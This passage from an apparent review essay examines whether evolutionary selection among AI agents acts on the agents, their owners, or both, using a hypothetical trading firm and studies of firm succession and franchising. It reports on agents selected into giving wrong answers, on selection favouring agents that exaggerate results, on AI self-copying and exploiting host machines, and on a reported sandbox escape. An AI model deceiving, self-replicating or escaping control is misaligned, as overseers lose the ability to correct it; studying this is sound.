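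His reply depends on how much the breeders' criteria differ. Dog owners wanted hunters, herders and companions, but trading firms mostly want profit. A thousand firms that each copy whatever earns most would act like one breeder with a single goal, except that each firm would control only its own agents and no one could control or stop the overall trend.

Boudry uses chess programs to answer the worry that selecting AI for cognitive ability will close the gap that makes control possible. People have selected these programs for playing strength for decades, and those far stronger than any grandmaster are no harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

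Chess is a narrow test because a chess program has no access to anyone's bank account. The two sides disagree about whether ability and controllability are correlated traits, meaning they tend to change together. If they are, selecting for one will also change the other, even if the breeder doesn't want it to.

An experiment prompted partly by this debate found such an effect for a different pair of traits. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to twenty agents for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, every token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit, so an agent that wrote 310 tokens a round, about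 the average at the start, lost 210 units each time and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

Over ten runs of the token market, average output fell from 309 to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The market put no price on accuracy, which fell because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, and the surviving prompts discouraged this. One began, "You are a silent calculator". In a second market, where tokens were free and a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose to 94%. In a control population, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy drifted up from 38% to 67%, a change that was not statistically significant. Rewording alone therefore doesn't explain the fall in accuracy in the token market.

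Each side can cite this result. The agents did not know the market's rules and received no feedback, so a harmful trait spread without scheming. But the market that fined errors produced accurate agents, as the breeder view predicts when the selection criterion matches what people want. The experiment used one model, and the researchers chose arithmetic because the link between accuracy and written reasoning was already well known. The experiment does not show that ability and controllability change together, although a similar one could select for ability and measure how readily each generation accepts correction.

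Boudry accepts that downstream platforms can undo a developer's selection for docility and cause harm, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but he attributes the harm to people's intentions rather than to blind evolution. The two sides hardly differ on the facts here. If its agents are obedient, the platform gets what it selected for and keeps control of its own copies, but the original developer has lost control of the lineage. The claim that owners keep control can therefore hold for each owner without holding for the company that built the model.

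A harder objection to the comparison with breeders is that tests examine only behaviour and so can miss rare failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He grants that this carries risks, and *The Selfish Machine* mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

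The precedent shows that breeding without understanding is possible, but it doesn't make rare failures easier to find. Suppose Anna's files cause one disastrous trade in every 10,000. A test of 1,000 trades has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If her 43 agents each make ten trades a day, she can expect a disastrous trade about once every 23 trading days.

More searching does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models a population whose members choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any generation. If the first succeeds 80% of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its members choose it. Suppose agents generate variants of themselves and keep those that score best, but the evaluator wrongly favours an even split. Trying more variants then makes them converge on the even split faster, while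 their measured performance improves. By the paper's formula, a population that settles there typically multiplies by about 18% less per generation than it could. Natural selection acts on real outcomes, so it can eventually correct the mistake, but perhaps slowly. An owner with a poor criterion may therefore do worse with a more capable breeding programme.

Deception would weaken the breeder's position further. Müller and colleagues hold that language models already show deceptive competence, and that this gives them leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry replies that deception in the biological sense requires something that benefits from it. If a moth's misleading wing markings work, its genes become more common, but a deployed language model's future does not depend on how well it misleads anyone. He regards apparent deception in these models as an imitation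 of the human writing they learned from.

His point is stronger for a model than for a configuration. If Anna copies the files whose agents report the best results, files that lead agents to exaggerate will spread, creating the feedback that Boudry describes for the moth. In the mathematical model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), selection favours deception if deceiving raises an AI's fitness beyond its real usefulness. Harris suggests that basing reproduction on objective criteria rather than human judgement could reduce the risk. Anna could, for instance, judge her agents by the broker's statements instead of their own summaries.

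The two sides also disagree about how near the danger is. Boudry disputes that the Darwin Gödel Machine is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, because people chose the two sets of coding problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, that largely determine which of its agents have descendants. Müller and colleagues respond by pointing to their cases of self-copying, including one in which the AI exploited weaknesses in the machines that hosted it. They add that these abilities did not evolve but could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

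A reader's comment on *What Does AI Want?* cites a more recent case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in is evidence that developers can lose control of what agents do. Feral evolution would also require copies that persist without their owner's support and pass on their differences. An obedient agent could start that process too, if its owner told it to spread and then lost the means to stop it. Rana and Singh propose that regulators add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing checks, which would give both sides of the debate something to measure.

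This disagreement is partly about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the benefits lost by giving up a technology, as with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a collapse of civilisation.

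### When "selfish" explains anything

Some of the dispute would remain even if both sides agreed on every fact. *Evolvable AI* asks who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry compares this to saying that poodle genes manipulate people's taste for fluffy dogs. That description is not false, because in Dawkins's metaphor any gene that spreads well counts as selfish. But people's taste for fluffy dogs already explains why there are so many poodles.

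The two sides also use the word "selfish" differently. Hendrycks's definition covers any behaviour that helps an agent's information to spread, whereas Boudry and Friederich call an agent selfish only if its own survival is one of its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. The silent calculators in the token market are close to selfish in Hendrycks's sense, since they took payment for answers that were mostly wrong, but they are not selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Pilgrim and colleagues say that the result resembles the behaviour Hendrycks described, but that no agent was pursuing its own interest.

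*The Selfish Machine* argues that when people pass on superstitions or catchy tunes without much thought, it helps to ask what makes the idea itself good at spreading. The question is less useful when people deliberately choose and revise their traditions. Its usefulness for Anna's firm also changes over time. While she compares files and decides which to copy, her preferences explain most of what spreads. If a script later copies whichever files earned the most, her wishes explain the profits but not the spread of an irrelevant preference for mining shares in the same files. To explain that, an observer has to look at the files that carried the preference.

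## The view that owner and agents are selected together

Anna's wishes explain her firm's profits, and her files explain why it tends to buy mining shares. On the third view, we don't have to choose between Anna and her files, because Anna, her assets and her agents always compete together as one firm. The firm's success or failure determines which of its parts become more common.

### Routines as the genes of firms

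Economists described firms in evolutionary terms long before AI agents existed. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), compared a firm's routines to genes. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, define a routine as an organised group's disposition to act in a certain sequence when cued. After a large loss at Anna's firm, for example, a clerk might freeze the account, then reopen it once Anna has read the agent's log and signed. No single person holds the whole routine. It still exists at the weekend, when nobody performs it, and it survives a change of clerk if the new one learns the part.

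Routines pass between firms when employees change jobs or consultants bring methods from one client to another. A firm can also copy its own routines when it builds a second plant modeled on the first. This copying is much less exact than gene copying, but Hodgson and Knudsen consider it exact enough to make routines replicators.

They then ask what the interactor is, and answer that it is the firm. Their argument uses a test. Let p(i, j) be the probability that i ceases to exist if j does, and let ε be a small number. A firm w with a set of routines R is an interactor only if:

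1. each routine r in R almost certainly perishes with the firm, so p(r, w) ≥ 1 − ε;
2. each routine is part of the firm's structure and meets the outside world through the firm;
3. the firm is nearly independent of any replicator or interactor x outside R, so p(x, w) < ε and p(w, x) < ε;
4. the firm's properties determine how many successors its routines can expect in a given environment.

An employee's personal skills are not among the firm's routines, because an accountant whose employer goes bankrupt takes them to the next job. A team is usually not an interactor, because it dissolves when its host firm does, so it does not meet the condition of independence. Anna's trading accounts are not interactors for the same reason, since all 43 close if the firm fails. By this test, the interactor in her case is the firm.

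### Whether a copied configuration belongs to the firm

Anna's AGENTS.md works much like a routine. It tells the agents what to do when certain cues occur, and the agents reach the market only through her firm. But the file may not perish with the firm. Hodgson and Knudsen's argument relies on know-how that people cannot readily write down or sell, so it disappears when they disperse, but Anna's know-how is already written down. Suppose there is a 30% chance that after a bankruptcy a creditor, a buyer or a former employee still has a working copy. Then p(r, w) is 0.7, well short of near-certainty, and the files resemble the accountant's skills, which were in the firm without being part of it. If Anna encrypts every copy and the key disappears with the firm, the probability approaches 1 and the files count as a routine.

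The language model causes the opposite difficulty. It survives Anna's bankruptcy, so it lies outside her firm. But if her files work with only one model, her firm may not survive if the model company withdraws it, so the firm depends on something outside itself. A firm that can switch models in a day does not have this problem.

Whether Anna's firm is a single unit therefore depends partly on contracts and computer security. It could stop being one as soon as somebody leaks the folder.

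### A person and an AI as one individual

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, raise the possibility that growing interdependence could merge humans and AI into one, much as complex cells arose when one microbe took up residence in another and the two eventually reproduced as one. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the article, suggests that humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled the information. It lists early signs such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers. In the summary, Hochberg says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost some autonomy in earlier transitions, which produced more stable wholes.

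Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that the two microbes that merged did not share control equally. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner that starts a merger will end up in charge, so humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position.

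Rainey calls a transition autogenic if the new part arises within the lineage that later absorbs it, as AI arises from human work. Transmissible cancers, which descend from an animal's own cells, show that a new lineage can at least begin within another. Rainey thinks people may not notice such a transition because the new part looks like a tool.

The transition also requires the composite itself to reproduce. Owner–AI pairs must give rise to new pairs that resemble them, so it is not enough for people to have children and for someone to copy the AI. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, states that human–AI systems would need to "vary, reproduce and transmit their organisation".

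### Three routes, tried on the trading firms

Rainey describes three ways humans and AI might come together. In one, an AI system persists and changes without reproducing. Today's large language models broadly fit, because companies keep retraining them and the improvements accumulate. Anna and Boris may both rely on such a model, and each update can change which traders prosper. If a new version reads company accounts better than any analyst, owners who leave the reading to their agents will gain on those who do it themselves. Selection then favours owners who work well with the model, but Anna and the model have no joint offspring, so Rainey largely excludes this case from full evolutionary individuality. He adds a borderline version, in which institutions ensure that people reproduce only together with a particular AI. The business equivalent would be a bank that lends to new firms only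 if they run on a certain model.

In another, AI systems form lineages of their own and enter partnerships with humans. Anna's configuration is close to this, since it multiplies, its copies can come to differ, and both sides gain, Anna in profit and the files in copies. Rainey expects the two sides of such a partnership to develop different interests, so that they need ways to police each other or choose their partners. Anna can delete an agent that does badly. But the partners do not reproduce together. Each new account adds an agent but no owner, so the firm has 43 agents and one owner. And if Boris obtains the folder, the lineage gains accounts while Anna loses her lead, whereas a mitochondrion cannot leave for a better host.

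In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) considers AI that children inherit from their parents the clearest candidate for a new individual. Such inheritance would require only a rule. If the law obliged parents to copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices, each child would start with an AI shaped by the parents' use, and families and their AI would vary, reproduce and compete as pairs. Parents already do something similar when they hand down a phone with its apps. Rainey answers the objection that a hammer also affects its owner's success and passes to heirs by noting that a hammer, unlike AI, hardly learns from its user or responds in real time.

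If Anna's two daughters each start a firm with a copy of her folder, and Boris's only son starts one with a copy of his, two of the three new firms will resemble Anna's. In each new firm, both the owner and the files descend from the parent firm. But a human generation lasts about 25 years, or 100 quarters, during which the owners and their scripts will have copied and edited the files many times, so what the grandchildren inherit would mostly reflect selection among files.

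### Firms that have offspring

Firms could reproduce faster than families, but Rainey's 2026 paper notes that businesses do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense, although they vary and compete. He made a similar point about human societies in 2023. One society may expand and replace another, as grey squirrels replaced red ones in parts of Britain, but it does not produce offspring societies the way a beehive produces new hives.

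Portable AI might change this for businesses. If an AI system contains a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and decision structures, someone can copy it to a new place and recruit people around it. Suppose Anna's branch manager leaves with the folder, finds a backer and hires three clerks, whom the agents train to freeze and reopen accounts as Anna's clerks do. The new firm will probably resemble Anna's more closely than one the manager rebuilt from memory. Rainey expects such firms to choose, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines. This could also happen with obedient agents, if the manager tells them to rank applicants by how quickly they learn the procedures.

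This case meets Rainey's condition, but it supports joint selection less than it first appears to. The new firm resembles the old one mainly because of the folder, which does not include Anna. Someone who thinks selection shifts to the agents could accept every detail of the case and call the firms interactors and the files replicators. For owner and agents to be selected together, the new firm would also have to inherit something that affects growth and did not come from the files, such as Anna's way of dealing with lenders.

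A reproducing whole also has to withstand competition among its parts. Rainey's 2023 paper includes an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein, red or green. The researchers filled 60 wells with an equal mixture, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of the communities and started the next round with two samples of about 100 cells from each of the other 30. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, the mixture lasted.

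Selection among wholes can therefore hold back selection among their parts, but here this required removing half the wholes every two days. Firms fail much less often, and Anna's firm opens new accounts every quarter. If one version of her files multiplied quickly within the firm but harmed it in the long run, competition between firms would probably not correct the problem in time to save hers, so Anna would have to notice it herself.

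### Copies that accept deletion

A group of copies could also suppress this internal competition on its own. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. He argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

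The advantage comes from free copying and deletion. A superorganism could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman suggests that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The superorganism could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also delete each copy after a limited time, before experience changed its values. An emulation that cared only about its own survival would resist these practices.

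In a competitive market, the number of emulations would grow until their wages only just covered the cost of running them, so even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for computing power. An improved emulation that copied itself without limit would drive down its own wage, but a superorganism with stable shared values could limit its numbers and keep the profit without relying on patents or copyright.

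To explain why an emulation would accept deletion, Shulman suggests that some people already hold suitable views about personal identity. He cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives destruction and exact reconstruction elsewhere. Acceptance is much easier to explain for obedient agents, because they accept deletion if their owner wants it. Anna could reset all 43 agents to one saved folder every night. Differences between them would then last no longer than a day, so selection inside the fleet would have almost no variation to act on. But each agent would also lose what it had learned, unless someone added the useful lessons to the saved folder. Whoever did that would largely control how the fleet changed.

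Shulman's superorganism, however, has no owner. Its members earn their own wages, and its aims are those of the lineage. Anna's fleet would come close to this if she died and her heirs left the mandate running. Shulman's argument therefore supports selection among groups of copies, and extends to owners only if an owner's capital and decisions matter to the group's success. It is also a brief sketch without a formal model. The abstract of his January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Oxford Martin School, 2010), extends the idea to intelligent software in general.

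### An owner who grows and never copies

Anna's firm fails Rainey's condition as long as no one starts a new firm from it, because it grows without having offspring. But selection may not require reproduction. Hodgson and Knudsen use George Price's general definition of selection, which includes picking some members of a set, like choosing apples from a fruit stall. By this definition, if a recession bankrupts the firms that held on to their losses, selection has acted on firms even though none of them copied anything.

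Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) go further in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, arguing that selection needs only some stability over time in the mix of types in a population. Inheritance from parents is one source of that stability, but there can be others. In their computer model, the environment produces units of two types, A and B, and an extinction event regularly wipes them all out. Each A leaves a lasting change in its surroundings that makes them more likely to produce A's, even though no A is the parent of another.

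In the simplest version, the B's started with twice the A's production rate and left no such change. With unlimited resources, the A's still made up 83% of the population after two extinction events. In a version with 100 linked compartments, only one of which produced A's at the start, the A's had almost completely taken over after 35 extinction events, although each B lasted twice as long as each A. But when both types changed their surroundings and the A's did so twice as effectively, the B's longer life kept the two types about equally common.

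Papale and colleagues mention corporations as possible cases but did not model them. In a hypothetical business parallel, Anna's success persuades a bank to lend to founders who sell losing positions early. Her firm later closes, but the bank keeps its policy, which leads to more firms like hers. Owners like Anna become more common, although she never trained a successor or copied a file.

Unlike the units in the simulations, Anna has actually grown. Whether her growth is selection depends on what we count. The number of owners has not changed, since there is still one Anna and one Boris. Her share of the accounts has risen, but accounts multiply because somebody copies the folder, so this count depends on copying files again. A clearer case would be an owner who makes every trade herself from a single account. Her share of all the capital in the market could rise for years without any copying.

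Owners who only grow can therefore be selected, but this selection soon nears a limit. The average growth rate of Anna's and Boris's combined accounts is 12.5% a quarter at the start, about 16% after two years and about 19% after five. It cannot pass Anna's own rate of 20% unless somebody improves on what she does. Papale and colleagues accept a similar limit. None of their simulations introduces new variants, and they say that explaining new traits requires a population that renews itself. Growth can make the best existing owner dominant, but further improvement depends on what Anna learns or on changes to the files.

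### Where the three views part

The three views make different predictions about five things that observers could check.

| Point of dispute | Selection acts on the agents | Selection acts on the owners | Selection acts on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Files keep their advantage under a new owner, while the owner's habits fade | Successors learn enough of an owner's judgement to keep the advantage | The advantage lasts only if the files and the owner's assets or habits pass on together |
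| Variation | Firms differ in growth mainly because their files differ | Firms differ mainly because their owners judge differently, including about files | Firms differ mainly in how well owner and files fit each other |
| Who approves copies | Scripts and standing mandates, which copy whatever earned most | Owners, who sometimes refuse a profitable copy | The firm, through a routine for approval that its offspring inherit |
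| Competition inside one owner's fleet | The fastest-spreading files win, even at the firm's expense | The owner notices harmful files and removes them | Firms that control this competition outlast those that do not |
| Imitation between owners | Copied files work about as well for a rival | Copied files help a rival little without the first owner's judgement | Copied files help a rival only together with the routines and assets around them |

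The view that owner and agents are selected together is the easiest of the three to state so loosely that no result could count against it, since every firm has both an owner and files. To be informative, it has to predict that the particular combination of owner and files matters. It would be supported if Anna and Boris each did worse after swapping files, and if firms founded from Anna's inherited both her files and the habits that make them work.

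## How owners' strategies pass on, compared with copied agents

To see whether an owner's advantage outlasts the owner, economists have compared firms before and after an owner dies, retires or hands the firm to someone else. Management researchers have followed chains that try to reproduce one successful business many times. Fewer studies cover the copying of agents, though the mechanism is simpler. Passing on an owner's strategy and copying an agent differ in fidelity, speed and the number of successors one source can supply at once.

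### Heirs and hired managers

Comparing firms that pass to a son or daughter with firms that hire an outsider is a misleading way to study inheritance if families keep the thriving firms and leave the troubled ones to outsiders, or the reverse. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2007) avoids this problem by using Danish records on the children of departing chief executives. A firm was more likely to pass to a family member if the chief executive's first child was a boy. The sex of a first child is random and unlikely to affect a firm's results in any other way. So if firms whose chief executives had firstborn sons later did worse than those whose chief executives had firstborn daughters, the choice of successor was probably the reason.

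Family successions lowered operating profit as a share of assets by at least four percentage points, so a firm with assets of 10 million kroner would earn at least 400,000 kroner a year less than under an outsider. The loss was larger in fast-growing industries, in industries with highly skilled workers and in relatively large firms. The pattern also appears outside Scandinavia. VoxDev's *Dynastic family CEO successions lead to worse management* draws on interviews with over 2,700 firms, many in emerging economies, and links succession within the family to worse management.

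Economists often attribute heirs' weaker performance to the small number of candidates a family can offer. *Underperformance in Family Successions* (2025), which follows 2,400 changes of chief executive in Norwegian family firms, proposes instead that heirs do worse because they lack work experience outside the family firm. If so, Anna can't count on training a successor who will do as well as she did. An heir who has worked only for a parent has had the best chance to absorb the parent's methods, but tends to do worse than someone who learned elsewhere.

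These studies compare heirs with outsiders and don't measure how much of a founder's strategy survives. A firm that hires a good outsider may keep its profits, but Boris can hire from the same job market, so the difference between the two firms would still fade. Anna's accounts grow 15 percentage points a quarter faster than Boris's. If this lead comes from her judgement and each successor keeps half of it, it would be 7.5 points under the next owner and less than 4 under the one after that. Any part of the lead that comes from her files would pass to both successors in full, as long as the files still suited the market.

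### When a founder dies

Founders often leave because a firm is failing or because a buyer has offered a good price, so the firm's later results are weak evidence of how much the founder mattered. The timing of a death depends much less on the firm's prospects. Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, therefore studied nearly 1,500 deaths of entrepreneurs in Norway. They started from tax records on 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015 and counted anyone who held at least 10% of a firm at its founding as an entrepreneur. They compared the yearly accounts of firms that lost an entrepreneur with those of firms that did not.

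After a founder died, small firms often did not survive, while larger ones had lasting losses that averaged about 60% of their sales. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* reports that firms more than eight years old also had a large, lasting fall in sales. A founder's death also made a firm about 2.5 percentage points less likely to reach the top tenth by sales or employment.

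Some of this could result from any sudden change of leader. To check, Becker and Hvide compared firms whose founding chief executive died with firms whose hired chief executive died. Both kinds of firm had to find a new leader at short notice, but the firms that lost a founder did much worse. The researchers conclude that founders contribute something that successors find hard to replace.

This result supports the breeder view's requirement that owners can greatly affect a firm's growth. But it also weakens the view, because most of what owners contribute doesn't seem to pass to later owners, which makes the second term of the Price equation strongly negative.

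The effect was weaker when the founder did not work in the firm and had mainly provided the money. Anna's case is similar, since she supplies capital and a mandate and leaves the trading to her agents. If the Norwegian pattern holds for firms like hers, her death should harm the business less than the death of a founder who traded in person. But the Norwegian firms relied on employees, who can leave when a founder dies, and there is no comparable study of firms run by agents.

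### Chains that copy a working business

Human organisations can copy a way of doing business quite faithfully if they put enough effort into it. *Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) describes how chains do this. A firm first changes its business until it has a model that works. It then freezes the model and reproduces it in many places under the direction of a central organisation.

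*Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) distinguishes the template, a working example that the firm copies, from the Arrow core, the full and correct specification of the reproducible features that make the business succeed and the settings where they work. The template only approximates the Arrow core. A profitable print shop might owe its success to its opening hours and nothing to its carpet, but its owner can't be sure, so a cautious chain copies both.

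Szulanski told INSEAD Knowledge that companies "don't know why what they do really works". They start by copying what they think matters, then find they have left out something important and copied things that are useless or even comical. He therefore recommends making an exact copy and comparing it with the original before changing anything. Intel has copied its chip factories this way, down to the paint on the walls, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*.

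Several studies of franchises support this advice. In a franchise, a company sells others the right to run its business model, and a master licensee buys the right to build a whole network in one country. *Growing through copying* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2008) studied one such transfer to 23 countries and measured how exactly each master licensee copied the blueprint for building a network. It found that networks that copied more exactly grew more, and that the benefit of exact copying in the first year persisted for several years. BYU's *When innovation hurts* reports that adapting the plan to the market, as businesses are usually advised to do, may stunt growth for several years.

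Adapting a practice can also make it harder to transfer. Jensen and Szulanski, in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, found this, against their expectation, when they analysed 122 cross-border transfers of good practice within companies. Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, in *Reproducing Knowledge*, followed the outlets of a large franchise in the United States and linked inaccurate copying to failure.

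The firms in all these studies chose how closely to copy. Licensees who followed the blueprint may also have been more diligent in other ways, which would make exact copying look more useful than it is. Even so, the studies show that people can pass on strategies better than the record of heirs suggests. McDonald's kept growing after Ray Kroc, who built the chain, died in 1984, because its way of running a restaurant did not depend on him.

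This kind of fidelity is harder to maintain as a business grows. *Scaling Rapidly While Maintaining Adherence to Operational Routines* (2022) used data on every American outlet that a large non-food franchise chain created over eleven years. The more the chain concentrated on reproducing its routines in new outlets, the less closely existing outlets followed them. Esade's *Can companies grow too fast?* explains that opening new locations takes managers' attention away from the practices that made the business successful.

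Copying files avoids this problem, because the thousandth copy of Anna's folder is as exact as the first, and making it does not alter the other 999. Anna also doesn't need to know which lines in the folder matter, because a full copy includes them all, the preference for mining shares along with the useful rules. She still has to give each account capital and credentials, so money limits the number of accounts long before copying does.

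### What the law carries past an owner's death

A way of working passes on through training and templates, but an owner's wishes can also pass on through law. In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else, called the principal. This authority ends when the principal dies, with narrow exceptions such as powers that secure a debt, though American law lets it continue until the agent has notice of the death. A durable power of attorney, which lets an agent manage the principal's affairs after the principal loses the capacity to do so, also ends at death.

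The person who sets up a trust, the settlor, transfers property to trustees, who must manage it for the beneficiaries according to the settlor's terms. The trustees own the property in law, so they still hold it after the settlor dies. The traditional common-law limit on a trust's duration was the lifetime of someone alive at the start plus 21 years. England now allows most private trusts 125 years, and some American states, including South Dakota, allow them to continue forever.

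The effect on Anna's standing mandate depends on how she holds her firm.

- **She trades in her own name.** Software is not a legal agent, and American courts generally treat a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Her death leaves nobody with the authority to trade until an executor takes over, but her agents can go on placing orders until someone tells the broker. Nothing in an ordinary AGENTS.md file detects that the owner has died.
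- **She trades through a company.** The company is the owner for which the agents work, and it survives her. The mandate stays in force unless the directors cancel it, and whoever inherits her shares can replace the directors.
- **She leaves the firm to a trust.** The terms can direct the trustees to keep the files running and the profits invested. The trustees must still exercise care, and a court can let them depart from the terms if circumstances that Anna did not foresee would defeat their purpose.

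If Anna wants her mandate to end when she dies, she can add a rule that the agents stop trading when she has not checked in for 30 days. Without that rule, an obedient agent can't tell from the instruction to expand whether Anna meant it to apply after her death. An agent that serves what she intends as well as what she says would have reason to stop and ask her executor.

In each of these cases, a person can review the mandate when Anna dies, so the law gives owners' successors some control over what spreads, but they rarely get to use it. If Anna founds her firm at 35 and dies at 80, her heirs get that chance only after 180 quarters of copying. A trust narrows the heirs' choice further, because the trustees must follow Anna's wishes, not their own. The law can therefore preserve an owner's purpose for longer than most families would, even when it preserves none of her skill.

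### Why digital copies need not degrade

A stored file can also change by accident, as when a disk fault turns a 0 into a 1. Engineers keep such errors from accumulating by storing information redundantly. The simplest method is to keep three copies of a file, compare them regularly, and replace any bit that differs with the value in the other two. If each bit has probability p of flipping between comparisons, and the copies fail independently, the majority will be wrong about a given bit with probability roughly 3p².

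The files that make an agent unique take up about 50 KB, or 400,000 bits. If each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of being corrupted each month, a single copy has about a 0.5% chance of at least one error in a year. With three copies compared monthly, the chance that an error survives is about one in 70 billion a year, and two more copies would make it some 300 million times smaller. In practice, disk faults are far less likely to change an agent than people who edit its files or software that corrupts every copy at once.

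Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman build on this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) to argue that AGI, meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can, could keep an institution's goals fixed for an extremely long time. Human institutions drift because their members die and the successors have different values and read the founding documents differently. An institution run by AGI systems could store a detailed account of its goals with error correction and use saved versions to restore any system that had drifted. It could even keep systems able to answer questions about what the founders wanted. They think such an institution could competently pursue the same goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years, as long as no outside force destroyed it.

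The argument is stronger for stored information than for behaviour. If an agent's goals sat in a separate file and learning never affected them, protecting the file would protect the goals. OpenClaw only partly separates goals from learning. Anna's mandate is in AGENTS.md and her agents' lessons are in MEMORY.md, but the model reads both, so a year of notes about failed trades could make an agent apply the same mandate much more cautiously. Anna could prevent this by restoring the original memory every month, but her agents would lose the lessons. Replacing the language model could also change how an agent applies a mandate, even if the file stayed the same.

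Perfect copying also yields no new variants, and experiments with self-copying programs show how serious a cost that can be.

### Firms that copy their managers

Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), applies digital copying to whole companies. He starts with the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that nobody can copy the people who make up a company, so it can't reproduce its culture reliably or even keep it as it ages.

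Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow the work of 200,000 employees, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. The company could also copy successful teams with their mix of skills, so Patel expects the unit of replication to become whichever group of talent has proved most effective. The copies could send what they learned back to a central version, whereas no human chief executive can absorb the experience of thousands of managers.

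This would remove the limits that franchises face. A chain that opens a hundred outlets has to train a hundred managers, while an AI firm would need only enough computing power to run a hundred copies of one. Patel still expects the market to decide which firms do well, because a company that plans everything internally needs profits and losses to correct its mistakes. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He also assumes AGI with the judgement and unwritten knowledge of the best employees, much more than Anna's trading agents have.

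The essay is relevant to the three views mainly because it raises the question of who owns the copied manager. If AI Sundar carries the chief executive's judgement into thousands of copies, judgement that used to die with a person becomes part of a configuration that could be sold, stolen or left to an heir. The chief executive's skill would then be heritable in the way the breeder view needs, but it would no longer depend on the chief executive.

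### How fast an advantage spreads

Suppose a new variant of an agent starts with 1% of all copies, and each copying round produces 10% more descendants of the variant than of the others. Its odds, meaning its share divided by everyone else's share, rise by a factor of 1.1 each round. They start at 1/99 and have to reach 99 for the variant to make up 99% of the copies, which is an increase by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The number of rounds is therefore:

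n = ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96

The same sum applies to a strategy that passes from parents to children, if the children copy it perfectly.

| One round takes | For example | Time from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| A week | A script that copies the best files every weekend | Under 2 years |
| A quarter | New accounts at a firm like Anna's | 24 years |
| A year | A chain that opens new outlets every spring | 96 years |
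| 30 years | Parents who hand a strategy to their children | About 2,900 years |

The contrast is real, but the table exaggerates it by keeping the advantage per round the same. An advantage of 10% a week compounds to a factor of about 142 in a year, and few trading rules are that much better than their rivals. If the better files give their owner only 10% more growth a year, they would still take 96 years to spread, even if copied every week.

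Weekly rounds help if someone uses each week's results to move resources between variants. Anna can do this inside her own firm by running two versions of her files and shifting accounts from the worse to the better every Friday. The better version may then replace the other within months. Change between firms is slower because a firm has to earn profits before it can grow. At the growth rates of Anna's and Boris's firms, her share would take about 17 years to go from 1% to 99%.

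Anna could live to see all of that. She would need no successor or heirs, so people's inaccuracy in passing on strategies would not slow her firm down. An owner's long life also makes breeding possible, since one person can apply the same criterion to many generations of files. Owners' mortality matters most for advantages that take longer than a career to spread.

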